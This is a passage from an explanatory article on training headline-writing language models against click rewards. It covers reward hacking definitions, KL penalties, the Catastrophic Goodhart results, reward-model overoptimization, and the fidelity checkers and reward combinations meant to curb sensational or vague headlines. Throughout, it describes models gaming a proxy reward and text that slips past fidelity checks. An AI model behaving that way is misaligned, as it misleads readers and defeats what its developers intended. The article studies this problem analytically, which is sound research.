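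K reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary, even though the researchers targeted none of them directly. But a knowledge block that recommends curiosity gaps could reduce hyperbole while encouraging vague headlines. Some curiosity gaps are fair because the headline gives the main news and leaves only the explanation for the article, but others are as empty as the vague bus headline. The abstract lists no improvement in the headline's agreement with the article or in how much of the article's content it conveys.

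### What the human evaluators preferred

In the later version of the study, human evaluators preferred headlines from the model trained with K 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the model trained with ordinary DPO. The remaining 30.5% of choices went to neither model. The advantage is modest, but chance is unlikely to explain it, since the abstract reports p < 0.001. A 6.5-point gap would need roughly 1,800 independent choices to reach that level, which suggests the evaluation was fairly large.

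ScienceBlog reported a larger difference, based on an earlier version of the study with a different evaluation. About 150 participants chose the knowledge-guided model's headlines as best 44% of the time, and chose the ordinary model's headlines and the original human-written ones around 30% of the time each. The method's lead over ordinary DPO fell from about 14 points in that version to 6.5 in the later one, and the later figures are the ones to use.

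Participants in the earlier evaluation described the ordinary model's headlines as catchy but suspicious. This fits the problem with the engagement reward, because a click records that a headline caught a reader's attention but not that she was suspicious of it. Like stated intentions, the preference figures are also weak evidence about clicks, since a headline that people distrust when they compare it with others may still win an A/B test. ARF, an advertising research organisation, summarises the study as showing higher engagement, but the human evaluation measured preferences. Showing that K also increases clicks would require a live test of the generated headlines.

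The study is a Marketing Science Institute working paper dated 31 December 2025, not a peer-reviewed journal article, and the researchers who developed the method also ran the comparison. Its figures for ordinary DPO are probably more reliable than its figures for the remedy. Counting how often a model writes "shocking" involves little judgement, and the rise is far too large to depend on the choice of evaluators. But the data come from one publisher, whose headlines were already emotional, and other data might amplify other words.

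### Penalising clickbait directly

One alternative is to subtract points from any headline that looks like clickbait. Wang and colleagues tried this, along with explanations from human experts, explanations that a language model proposed without seeing the data, and four existing systems for generating hypotheses. According to the abstract, none of these alternatives improved every measure at once, though penalising clickbait directly may well have reduced it.

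Such penalties may disappoint partly because, under the tilting formula, much of the probability removed from a penalized word can go to words the developer overlooked. Suppose "shocking" and "unbelievable" each start in 0.7% of headlines, never appear together, and have a reward advantage of 0.47. With β at 0.1, training raises each to about 30% of headlines. If the developer then subtracts 0.47 points from every headline with "shocking" but not from those with "unbelievable", "shocking" falls to 0.4% and "unbelievable" rises to about 44%. The share of headlines with either word drops from 61% to 44%.

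A broader detector would catch both words, but it would also penalise some headlines that use strong language accurately, such as one reporting that a bus crash killed eleven people and shocked a town. Detectors also often flag different headlines as clickbait, so a model trained against one detector could learn wordings that only the others would flag.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

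A stronger KL penalty helps, but it doesn't solve the problem well enough to make these remedies unnecessary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that a KL penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly, but also restricts what the model can learn and can lower performance. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in planning problems. The variety of a model's answers declined throughout training without the penalty, which preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The penalty was more useful when the original model was already capable, since staying close to a weak model preserves its weaknesses.

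A higher β restrains good changes to headlines as much as bad ones. To hold "shocking" to 2% of headlines despite a reward advantage of 0.47, a developer could raise β from 0.1 to about 0.44, which would limit the increase in the word's odds to a factor of 2.9. But if "Your bus ride costs 5% more from March" had the same advantage over a duller headline because it tells riders how the change affects them, its odds would also rise only 2.9-fold.

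*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general objection that keeping a model close to its starting point limits the damage from a flawed proxy, but the model still maximises that proxy. The paper argues for improving the reward instead, and points out that some recent large systems train successfully with no KL penalty. Its examples are reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program can check the answer, but a click predictor provides no such check.

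The penalty also cannot guarantee that texts with a higher proxy reward are better. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the sum of a text's true value and an error. They study heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Insurance losses from natural disasters are often heavy-tailed, since one hurricane can cost more than all the smaller storms of a decade. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero and its texts have no more true value than before.

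A trained model can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the reference model by very rarely writing a text that is greatly overrated. The more overrated the text, the smaller the penalty for the same gain. In an invented example, suppose the reference model writes a text with an undeserved reward of 1,000 once in a billion attempts. If the trained model writes it once in a hundred, the average reward rises by 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. Suppose another text has an undeserved reward of 100,000, and the reference model writes it once in 10^15 attempts. The trained model needs to write this text only once in 10,000 attempts to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence is about 0.0024.

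With light-tailed errors, extreme rewards are so improbable that this strategy loses its advantage. If the probability of a text fell exponentially with its reward, so that a reward of 1,000 had a probability of about e^−1000, gaining 10 points would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a text's true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty allows the optimal model's true value to grow without limit.

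Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are likely to have light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random strings, and the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually high. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the KL penalty weighted at β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 50 times the gain. They could not search every possible string, and they warn that future rewards from real-world sources may have heavier tails.

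Clicks are such a source, but a predicted click-through rate can't exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, so a developer who uses this rate as the reward avoids that case. A score without an upper limit, such as the logarithm of the odds, doesn't automatically have this protection.

The more serious difficulty for headlines is that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest this is why true performance fell in earlier experiments as training pushed a proxy higher, even though reward models appear to have light tails. With an engagement reward, "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded" earns extra clicks by making a false claim, so the same words that inflate its reward also reduce its value to readers. As a model moves towards such headlines, error rises and value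 falls, and this can happen with ordinary rewards and a moderate KL divergence, just as "Shocking" reached 43.7% without an extreme score.

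## Whether the behaviour counts as reward hacking

The Yale paper *From What Works to Why It Works* describes the increased use of the word "shocking" in headlines as reward hacking. Whether that is right depends on how one defines reward hacking and on whose goal the headlines are supposed to serve.

### The definition of Skalse and colleagues

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing what to do, possibly at random. For a headline model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible headlines for each article. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that policy π earns, and J_true(π) its average true reward, a score that measures the real goal. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

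J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The table gives invented numbers for the bus-fare article. The proxy is clicks, and the true reward is how well a headline serves the people who see it, scored from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often the reference model writes each headline.

| Headline | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Value to readers | Share before training |
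|---|---|---|---|
| "Transport committee publishes fare update" | 5 | 4 | 30% |
| "City bus fares to rise 5% in March" | 8 | 8 | 48% |
| "Your bus ride costs 5% more from March" | 12 | 9 | 20% |
| "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded" | 14 | 2 | 1% |
| "A change is coming that every bus rider should know about" | 16 | 3 | 1% |

The rewards are hackable because a model that switches from always writing the "City bus fares" headline to always writing the vague one doubles its clicks, while the value to readers falls from 8 to 3.

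Deleting the two misleading headlines would not change that. The other three rank in the same order by clicks as by value, but a model can also alternate between them at random. If it picks the committee headline or the "Your bus ride" headline with equal probability, it averages 8.5 clicks and a value of 6.5. If it always writes "City bus fares to rise 5% in March", it gets 8 clicks and a value of 8. Switching from the plain headline to the random mix therefore raises clicks and lowers value.

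Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When a model can assign any probabilities to its outputs, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. For a single article, identical ranking means that value must rise linearly with clicks, which is unlikely for any real audience. The same result holds even if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward.

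For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always some useful proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and is still unhackable, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot in a house with three rooms that are equally worth cleaning. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. An editor who lets software pick one of the first three bus headlines outright likewise has an unhackable reward, but a developer who trains a generator does not, because training can adjust the probabilities by any amount.

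By this definition, almost every engagement reward is hackable, so the label is little help in predicting how much harm to expect. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. For example, a model that moved from the "City bus fares" headline to the "Your bus ride" headline would gain both clicks and value.

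### Comparing the trained model with its starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the earlier definition doesn't separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. Training a model on the exact opposite of the true reward would make it worse, but nobody would choose that opposite as a proxy. They therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the outputs of a base policy, such as the reference model. Hacking then occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions.

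One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together with human drivers. When the researchers trained the cars to increase average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

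The click reward in the bus example passes the first test. Clicks and value have a correlation of about 0.67 across the reference model's headlines, because 98% of them come from the first three rows, where both rise together. The tilting formula then gives the result of training at different KL penalties, with clicks per 1,000 impressions as the reward.

| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Average clicks per 1,000 | Average value to readers |
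|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| No penalty | 16.0 | 3.0 |

Mild training helps readers, mostly by replacing the committee headline with the "Your bus ride" one. From β = 3 to β = 2, clicks rise and value falls, the kind of change that Skalse and colleagues' definition identifies. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred at β = 2, because readers are still slightly better off than before training, but it clearly has at β = 1.

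Their definition depends heavily on the reference model. Suppose that model already wrote each of the two misleading headlines 10% of the time, and the committee and "City bus fares" headlines 25% and 35% of the time. The correlation would then be about −0.11, and clicks would no longer qualify as a proxy. Training without a penalty would still end with the vague headline every time and serve readers just as badly, but this would not count as hacking under the definition. This could matter for a developer who starts from a model already fine-tuned on a sensational publisher's headlines.

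### When the click predictor is wrong

The bus numbers apply only if the reward counts real clicks. In training, the reward usually comes from a click predictor, so a model can also raise its score by finding headlines that the predictor overrates but real readers would ignore.

*Clickbait?* contains an early example from 2019. Its scorer learned to tell headlines that had attracted many comments from headlines written by a summarisation model. When the researchers trained a generator to maximise that score, it produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. The system worked only after they balanced the score against ordinary imitation of human headlines, and people then judged 60.8% of its headlines sensational. If the scorer were an untrained language model with a bias towards question headlines, like the one Jung and An tested, it could cause a subtler error by rewarding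 the generator for writing questions. A scorer could also overrate hyperbole. UC Davis describes a study of news tweets in which clickbait as a whole got more likes and retweets, but hyperbolic words reduced them.

A model can improve even when its headlines get fewer clicks than predicted. Suppose the predictor's errors are random noise, unrelated to a headline's appeal, and vary as much as the appeal does. A headline predicted to get six more clicks than average will then typically get three more, which is still an improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that real quality would keep rising with the predicted score if normally distributed noise of this kind were the only problem.

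In their own experiments it didn't. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, and then trained a text generator against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising throughout. The judge's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the judge's score followed the formula

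R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a reflects the early gains and b reflects how fast the errors overtake them. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, without making the result any better for a given distance travelled.

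That work used models that are now old, and its judge was a model, not a person. Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, although they train no separate reward model, and that Gao and colleagues' formula fits them too. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. In a test by Laidlaw and colleagues, again with a larger reward model as the judge, the score fell from 16.37 before training to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best KL penalty, the score after training was 16.81. It was 16.94 with a chi-squared divergence penalty, which grows much faster as a text becomes more likely than it was before training.

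Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a model can safely move for a given amount of data. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge closely matched this. Because of the logarithm, extra data adds little protection. A developer with ten times the 4,928 headline pairs that Jung and An trained on could let the KL divergence grow by only about 2.3 before further movement risked exploiting the predictor's errors.

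All these studies treat the judge's verdict as the true reward. For headlines, the equivalent would be a perfect count of clicks, but the bus example shows that even a perfect count can fail to track value to readers. Its click figures contain no error, yet value to readers rises and then falls, much as the judge's score does in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer who sees this rise and fall cannot tell from it whether the predictor is accurate about what readers will click.

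### Testing whether readers really click

A developer can find out which problem they have by running an A/B test on new articles that compares the reference model's headlines with the trained model's. If the predictor forecast 16 clicks per 1,000 impressions and the trained model's headlines get 8, the model has probably exploited the predictor. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 1.0% to 1.6% requires about 5,600 impressions for each version. Detecting smaller gains requires pooling data from many articles.

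Meta's trial of AdLlama measured real users' clicks, so errors in a click predictor cannot explain its 6.7% gain. Testing on people can also support a gain first seen with a simulated audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a model to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, then asked human participants which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Chance is very unlikely to explain that result, so the model had learned something that also worked on people, at least on their stated intentions.

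If clicks do rise, the developer still needs to know whether readers are better or worse informed. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* offers a usable design for testing this. Its researchers randomly assigned 629 American adults to an accurate, questioning or exaggerated headline, either alone or with the full article, and measured what they learned and believed. A second study with 1,674 participants repeated this for three news contexts. The headline-only groups are essential because most people who see a headline never click on it. A newspaper could run the same test on the bus headlines by asking readers how much fares were rising. If the trained model's headlines won more clicks but led to fewer correct answers, the predictor would have been right about clicks even though readers were worse informed.

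The right fix depends on this difference. More click data, a better predictor or a shorter training run can all reduce exploitation of the predictor, but none of them corrects a reward that accurately measures something readers don't benefit from.

### The publisher who only wanted clicks

A publisher could reply that when readers do click, this isn't reward hacking, because it wanted clicks, trained the model on them, and got them in the live test. Readers may be worse off, but on this view that is an externality, a harm to people outside the decision, like smoke from a factory. El and Zou note that economists often call such cases market failures.

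Current usage partly supports this objection. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as exposing a mismatch between the specified objective and the behaviour its designers intended. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise take the true objective to be what developers actually want. If a publisher wants nothing but clicks, the proxy and the true reward are the same, and only exploiting the predictor's errors counts as hacking.

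But few publishers want only clicks, even in the short term. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's full intention as the true reward and the written instruction as a proxy for it, because people leave many of their requirements unstated. An editor who asks for engaging headlines probably assumes that they will not include invented facts. One could test this by showing her the headline "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded" beside the article, which mentions no stranded passengers. If she would refuse to print it, the training reward omitted something the publisher wanted, and the model has hacked the reward by the publisher's own standard.

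Over several years, the publisher's goal may differ even more from the click count. Suppose, with invented figures, that each click earns 2 cents and each regular reader is worth $10 a year. The vague bus headline brings 8 more clicks per 1,000 impressions than "City bus fares to rise 5% in March", which is worth 16 cents. Losing one regular reader for every 62,500 impressions would cancel that gain within a year. No ordinary headline test could detect so small a loss, so a publisher could be hacking its own long-term goal even if the vague headline won every test. The vague headline could also be profitable overall, if fewer readers leave than that or if most of the traffic comes from people who will never return.

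Readers usually want to learn the news without wasting time. By that standard, the vague headline is a hack regardless of its effect on the publisher's revenue. The public's interest differs from both the reader's and the publisher's. A resident who enjoys being outraged might be content with the exploding-fares headline, but her neighbours are worse off if she then votes on transport policy believing that thousands were stranded.

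The same model, writing the same headline, may be hacking its reward from a reader's point of view and working as intended from the publisher's. Anyone who says that a click-trained model hacks its reward therefore needs to say whose goal it fails. The reader's goal is a fair standard for a newspaper that presents its headlines as reports of the news, because the newspaper has claimed that goal as its own. If a site makes no such claim, "externality" is the more accurate word. Whose goal the model fails also affects who has a reason to fix the problem. A publisher whose own long-term goal suffers has an incentive to add a fidelity term, but one that profits at readers' expense would need pressure from regulators, advertisers or the platforms that carry its links.

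### Where hacking begins

Aperstein and colleagues view clickbait as legitimate appeal taken beyond what is proportionate or editorially acceptable, so the two "differ in degree rather than kind". If they are right, no list of forbidden words can show where hacking begins, because the limit depends on the article as much as on the headline.

The idea of a scale suits emphasis well. A headline can call a fare rise small, notable, steep or explosive, and at some point the wording exaggerates the facts. The idea suits false claims less well, because "thousands stranded" is not a stronger version of anything in the article. Withholding information falls in between. A headline loses a little value each time it omits a detail, such as the date or the size of the rise, but once it no longer mentions fares it has lost the core claim, which Aperstein and colleagues themselves say a legitimate headline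 preserves.

Their standard also requires someone to decide what is proportionate or acceptable, and an editor, a reader and an advertiser may decide differently. Once that person's goal is fixed, the two formal definitions give different boundaries. If hacking means trading the true reward for clicks, it begins where value peaks, near β = 3 in the bus example. If it means leaving readers worse off than the reference model did, it begins at a lower β, between 2 and 1. The first boundary is the better target for a developer because readers lose some value anywhere past it, but the second is easier to test because it only requires a comparison with the reference model.

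Taking a device too far may eventually reduce clicks as well. Aperstein and colleagues cite research in which engagement falls when a headline is either too vague or too concrete. A model trained on clicks would then learn to write headlines that are only as vague as it takes to draw the most clicks. Readers who want the news from the headline itself would presumably be best served by something more concrete, but the training would not reward it.

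## How a fidelity term works, and why vague text can pass it

A fidelity term scores each headline against its article, usually with a checker, a model that estimates whether a source supports a given sentence. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this kind of support grounded factuality. A headline that repeats a newspaper's mistake about bus fares is false but still fully faithful to the article.

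Text can exaggerate without making a false claim. In "Brutal 5% bus fare rise hits city in March", every fact matches the article and only "brutal" is an overstatement. The methods below are likely to treat that word differently from one another.

### Ways to score fidelity

The oldest method measures the proportion of words or short phrases that a generated headline shares with a reference headline, usually written by a person. It takes almost no compute. But if the reference is "City bus fares to rise 5% in March", the false headline "City bus fares to fall 5% in March" shares seven of its eight words, while the accurate "Your bus ride costs 5% more from March" shares only three. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 test in which ROUGE, a common word-overlap score, sometimes rated summaries higher after researchers had inserted more errors.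 Word overlap would penalise "brutal" and "modest" equally, because the reference contains neither word.

An entailment model estimates whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. SummaC, a system from 2022, compares every sentence of a document with every sentence of its summary. It keeps the highest support score for each summary sentence, then averages those scores. This can fail when the support for one summary sentence is spread across the document, for example when an article gives the size of a fare rise in its first sentence and the start date in its tenth. If the generated text calls the rise "brutal", the article doesn't contradict the word, so a score that penalises only contradictions would probably let it through, though a score that requires positive support might not.

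Question-answering methods generate questions from the headline, answer them from the article, and calculate the share of answers that match the headline. "City bus fares to rise 5% in March" might produce the question "How much will fares rise?" One model writes the questions and another answers them, and a mistake by either affects the score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that the scores of one such system, QuestEval, did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors in a summary. The questions tend to be about names, amounts and dates. Few would have "brutal" as their answer, so these methods should mostly miss exaggerated tone.

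A small support checker estimates the probability that a document supports a given sentence. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced one with 770 million parameters, trained partly on artificial examples. For some of these, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences read together. It then rewrote the documents without one of those sentences, so that they no longer supported the claim. The checker learned from these pairs to look for support for every fact. Because the missing item was always a fact and not a matter of tone, the checker's response to "brutal" is hard to predict. Small checkers also react to changes in wording that leave the meaning the same. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck often gave lower scores to sentences rephrased in this way with a negation.

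A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that developers prompt with the article, the headline and instructions. It returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. It is the most flexible method and usually the most expensive. Judges often miss small contradictions in fluent text, according to *SAUCE* (2026), and *Rating Roulette* (2025) examines how the same judge can contradict its earlier ratings. Judges also rely on facts learned in training. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini documents that contradicted well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary documents. News often contradicts what a model learned in training, so this could affect headlines more than most texts.

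Developers can ask a judge about tone directly. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), four models rated on a five-point scale how misleading Chinese news headlines were. One change in the framing of the same event raised the average rating by 1.06 points for one model and by 0.33 for another. A judge could therefore penalise "brutal", but the size of the penalty would depend heavily on which model the developers chose. If they asked only whether the article supports the headline, the judge might still pass it.

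### Accuracy and cost

The usual benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, consists of documents and claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives results from *MiniCheck* on about 13,000 claims, with costs at 2024 prices.

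| Checker | Method | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC (version without extra training) | Entailment | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Small support checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Small support checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | Language-model judge | 75.3% | $107 |

Cost matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every headline the model writes. Scoring 64 headlines for each of 10,000 articles would take 640,000 checks, which would cost about $12 with MiniCheck and $5,300 with GPT-4 at the prices in the table.

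Accuracy has improved slowly since then. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.45%, from a model with 27 billion parameters. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, combines three models' verdicts and scored 79.51%, a statistical tie. The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. Results can also vary widely between set-ups. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that MiniCheck scored 61.6% on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set, far below its published 75.0%.

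Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a checker tends to make. In the same experiment, a leading commercial model scored about 74% and passed only 13–14% of unsupported claims, so it must have rejected many supported ones. Two fast, cheap models that Hobbs and Hinson tested had the opposite tendency, accepting almost 90% of supported claims but catching only about two thirds of unsupported ones. A lenient checker would let more exaggeration through, while a strict one would penalise a larger number of accurate headlines.

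The benchmark's closest match to headline writing is a set of one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase their articles heavily. On this set, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 85% of the unsupported summaries but accepted only 65% of the supported ones. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found a similar weakness in five leading checkers, which were biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of the source. A headline such as "Your bus ride costs 5% more from March" might therefore lose points for its wording, and a headline model could avoid this by copying the article's wording.

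Random errors in a checker, like those in a click predictor, would only weaken the signal. Across the whole benchmark, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 82% of supported claims and 23% of unsupported ones. Suppose a headline earns λ points if it passes and none if it fails, where λ is the weight of the fidelity term. At those rates, supported headlines would earn 0.59λ more on average than unsupported ones, compared with λ more under a perfect checker. Errors that depend on wording do more harm, because the headline model can learn which wordings pass.

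A checker used in training also has to rank bad headlines, since a headline with one error should score higher than one with three. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this kind of ranking by adding more and more errors to correct answers, from a single wrong date to changes in almost every detail. One method splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one. Its scores tracked the amount of error more closely than those of language-model judges.

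### Combining fidelity with clicks

Developers have to combine each headline's click score and fidelity score into a single reward. The table gives invented scores between 0 and 1 for the three bus headlines, and the reward each would get under three combination rules. The weighted sum uses λ = 0.5.

| Headline | Clicks | Fidelity | Weighted sum | Product | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
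| Specific: "City bus fares to rise 5% in March" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Hyperbolic: "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Vague: "A change is coming that every bus rider should know about" | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.225 | 0.713 | 0.75 |

A weighted sum sets the reward to clicks + λ × fidelity. A high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other, and λ sets how much fidelity counts relative to clicks. When λ is zero, the hyperbolic headline gets the highest reward. The vague headline scores 0.05 lower on clicks and 0.55 higher on fidelity, so it overtakes the hyperbolic one once λ exceeds 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The specific headline overtakes the hyperbolic one when λ exceeds about 0.55. It never overtakes the vague headline, because the two have the same fidelity and the vague one scores 0.25 higher on clicks.

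Like β, λ has to suit the scale of the click score. With raw click-through rates of around 0.01, a λ of 0.5 would make the fidelity term far outweigh the click score.

Chen, Wu and Ku (2023), in *HonestBait*, used a weighted sum to train a headline generator:

R = R_fr + α × R_faith + (1 − α) × R_sen

R_faith comes from an entailment model that compares the headline with the article, and R_sen measures how sensational the headline is. R_fr rewards forward references, phrases that point to something the headline doesn't reveal, such as "12 things a happy couple must do". Raising α moves weight from sensationalism to fidelity. But even at α = 1, when R_sen has no weight, R_fr keeps its full weight.

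Developers can also apply a weighted sum while a model is writing, without retraining it. Aperstein and colleagues adjust the probability of each possible next word, raising it for chosen engagement devices and lowering it for resemblance to clickbait. Their clickbait scorer takes only the headline as input, so it penalizes clickbait style without checking whether the headline is faithful to the article.

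Multiplying the scores makes it harder for clicks to compensate for low fidelity. A headline with zero fidelity gets a reward of zero, regardless of clicks. In the table, the hyperbolic headline falls to last place. Even with the maximum click score of 1, its reward would be 0.40, still below the specific headline's 0.475. Changing the units of the click score doesn't change the ranking. A low click score also reduces the reward, so a perfectly accurate headline that nobody would click gets almost none. The vague headline scores well on both parts and gets the highest reward by a wide margin.

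A threshold gives the full click reward to any headline with enough fidelity and zero to the rest. Clicks then cannot make up for low fidelity, but fidelity above the threshold adds no reward. With the threshold at 0.9, the hyperbolic headline gets zero, and the vague one beats the specific one on clicks alone. A strict threshold can also stall training. If every headline in a GRPO group fails, they all get zero, and the model cannot learn which came closest to passing.

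Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, combine a product with a graded threshold to train models that answer questions from retrieved passages. A checker estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence. A sentence gets no credit for support up to a threshold probability, and above it the credit rises to 1 as the probability approaches 1. If the threshold were 0.5, a sentence with a probability of 0.6 would get 0.26, and one with 0.95 would get 0.93. They multiply this credit by two pass-or-fail tests, one that rejects sentences copied from the passages and one that rejects empty sentences, so a sentence that fails either test gets no credit.

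A constraint with an adjustable multiplier lets the developer choose a level of fidelity instead of a weight. The model maximises clicks on condition that its average fidelity is at least, say, 0.9. Training uses the weighted sum, but after each round the developer's software changes λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (0.9 − average fidelity)

The software never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose λ starts at zero with a step size of 0.1, and the model always writes the headline with the highest total. It begins with the hyperbolic headline, whose fidelity is 0.5 below the target, so λ rises to 0.05 and then to 0.10. At 0.10, the vague headline has the highest total, so the model switches to it. Fidelity is now above the target, so λ falls slowly until the model briefly returns to the hyperbolic headline.

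The condition applies to the average, so high fidelity in some headlines can offset low fidelity in others. The mixture that draws the most clicks with an average fidelity of 0.9 uses the hyperbolic headline one time in eleven and the vague one the other ten. A threshold for each headline would rule out the hyperbolic one, but neither method ever favours the specific headline.

### Why vagueness escapes a one-way test

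An article that supports "City bus fares to rise 5% in March" also supports "Bus fares to rise", "Bus fares to change" and "A change is coming", because each statement follows from the one before it. Support requires only that the headline follow from the article, not the reverse, so a headline that claims little is easy to support.

Likewise, a statement can't be more probable than something that follows from it. A checker that gave the exact probability that a headline is true according to the article would never lower a headline's score for leaving out a detail. It would often raise the score, because each detail is one more thing that could be wrong. A more accurate checker would catch more headlines about stranded passengers, but greater accuracy would not make it reject the vague one.

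When a document doesn't support one fact in a claim, MiniCheck's training data can also include a shorter claim without that fact, labeled as supported if the document supports the rest. The label is correct, but a headline model trained against such a checker could fix any unsupported headline by deleting the unsupported detail instead of correcting it.

*Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish-language news, defines clickbait as deliberately omitting part of the information to make readers curious, and treats sensationalism as separate. By that definition, a text could still be clickbait even if a fidelity term removed every exaggeration.

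No published study seems to have tested fidelity checkers on vague or curiosity-gap headlines, so the vague headline's score of 0.95 is an assumption. A real checker might score it lower, perhaps because the article never says that every rider should know about the change. Chen and colleagues noted that ambiguous wording makes it harder to judge fidelity by comparing a headline's meaning with the article, but they did not measure the size of the effect.

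The closest evidence comes from Ramprasad and Wallace, who gave several checkers content-free phrases, such as "the document discusses", in place of summaries. MiniCheck and three other specialised checkers scored these phrases more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was much less affected. The phrases may have scored well because they resembled text that the checkers associated with accurate summaries. That would be a flaw in those checkers, but a vague headline can pass even a checker without it.

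*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) presents a system for finding and correcting harmful omissions in news previews, which consist of a headline and an image. A trained model judges whether a preview misleads by omission and explains why, and the explanation guides the correction. This problem is related to vagueness but different, because a preview that leaves out context can give readers a false impression, while the vague bus headline gives them hardly any impression of the news at all.

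### Adding informativeness

A second test can work in the opposite direction and measure how much of the article the headline conveys. *LongSumEval* (2026) tests summaries for both consistency and coverage. To test consistency, it generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source. To test coverage, it generates questions from the source and measures the share that the summary can answer. For the bus article, the coverage questions might be what is changing, in which direction, by how much, and when. The specific headline answers all four, the hyperbolic one answers the first two, and the vague one answers none.

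Suppose a developer adds informativeness to the weighted sum with a weight of 0.4 and keeps λ at 0.5. The informativeness scores are again invented.

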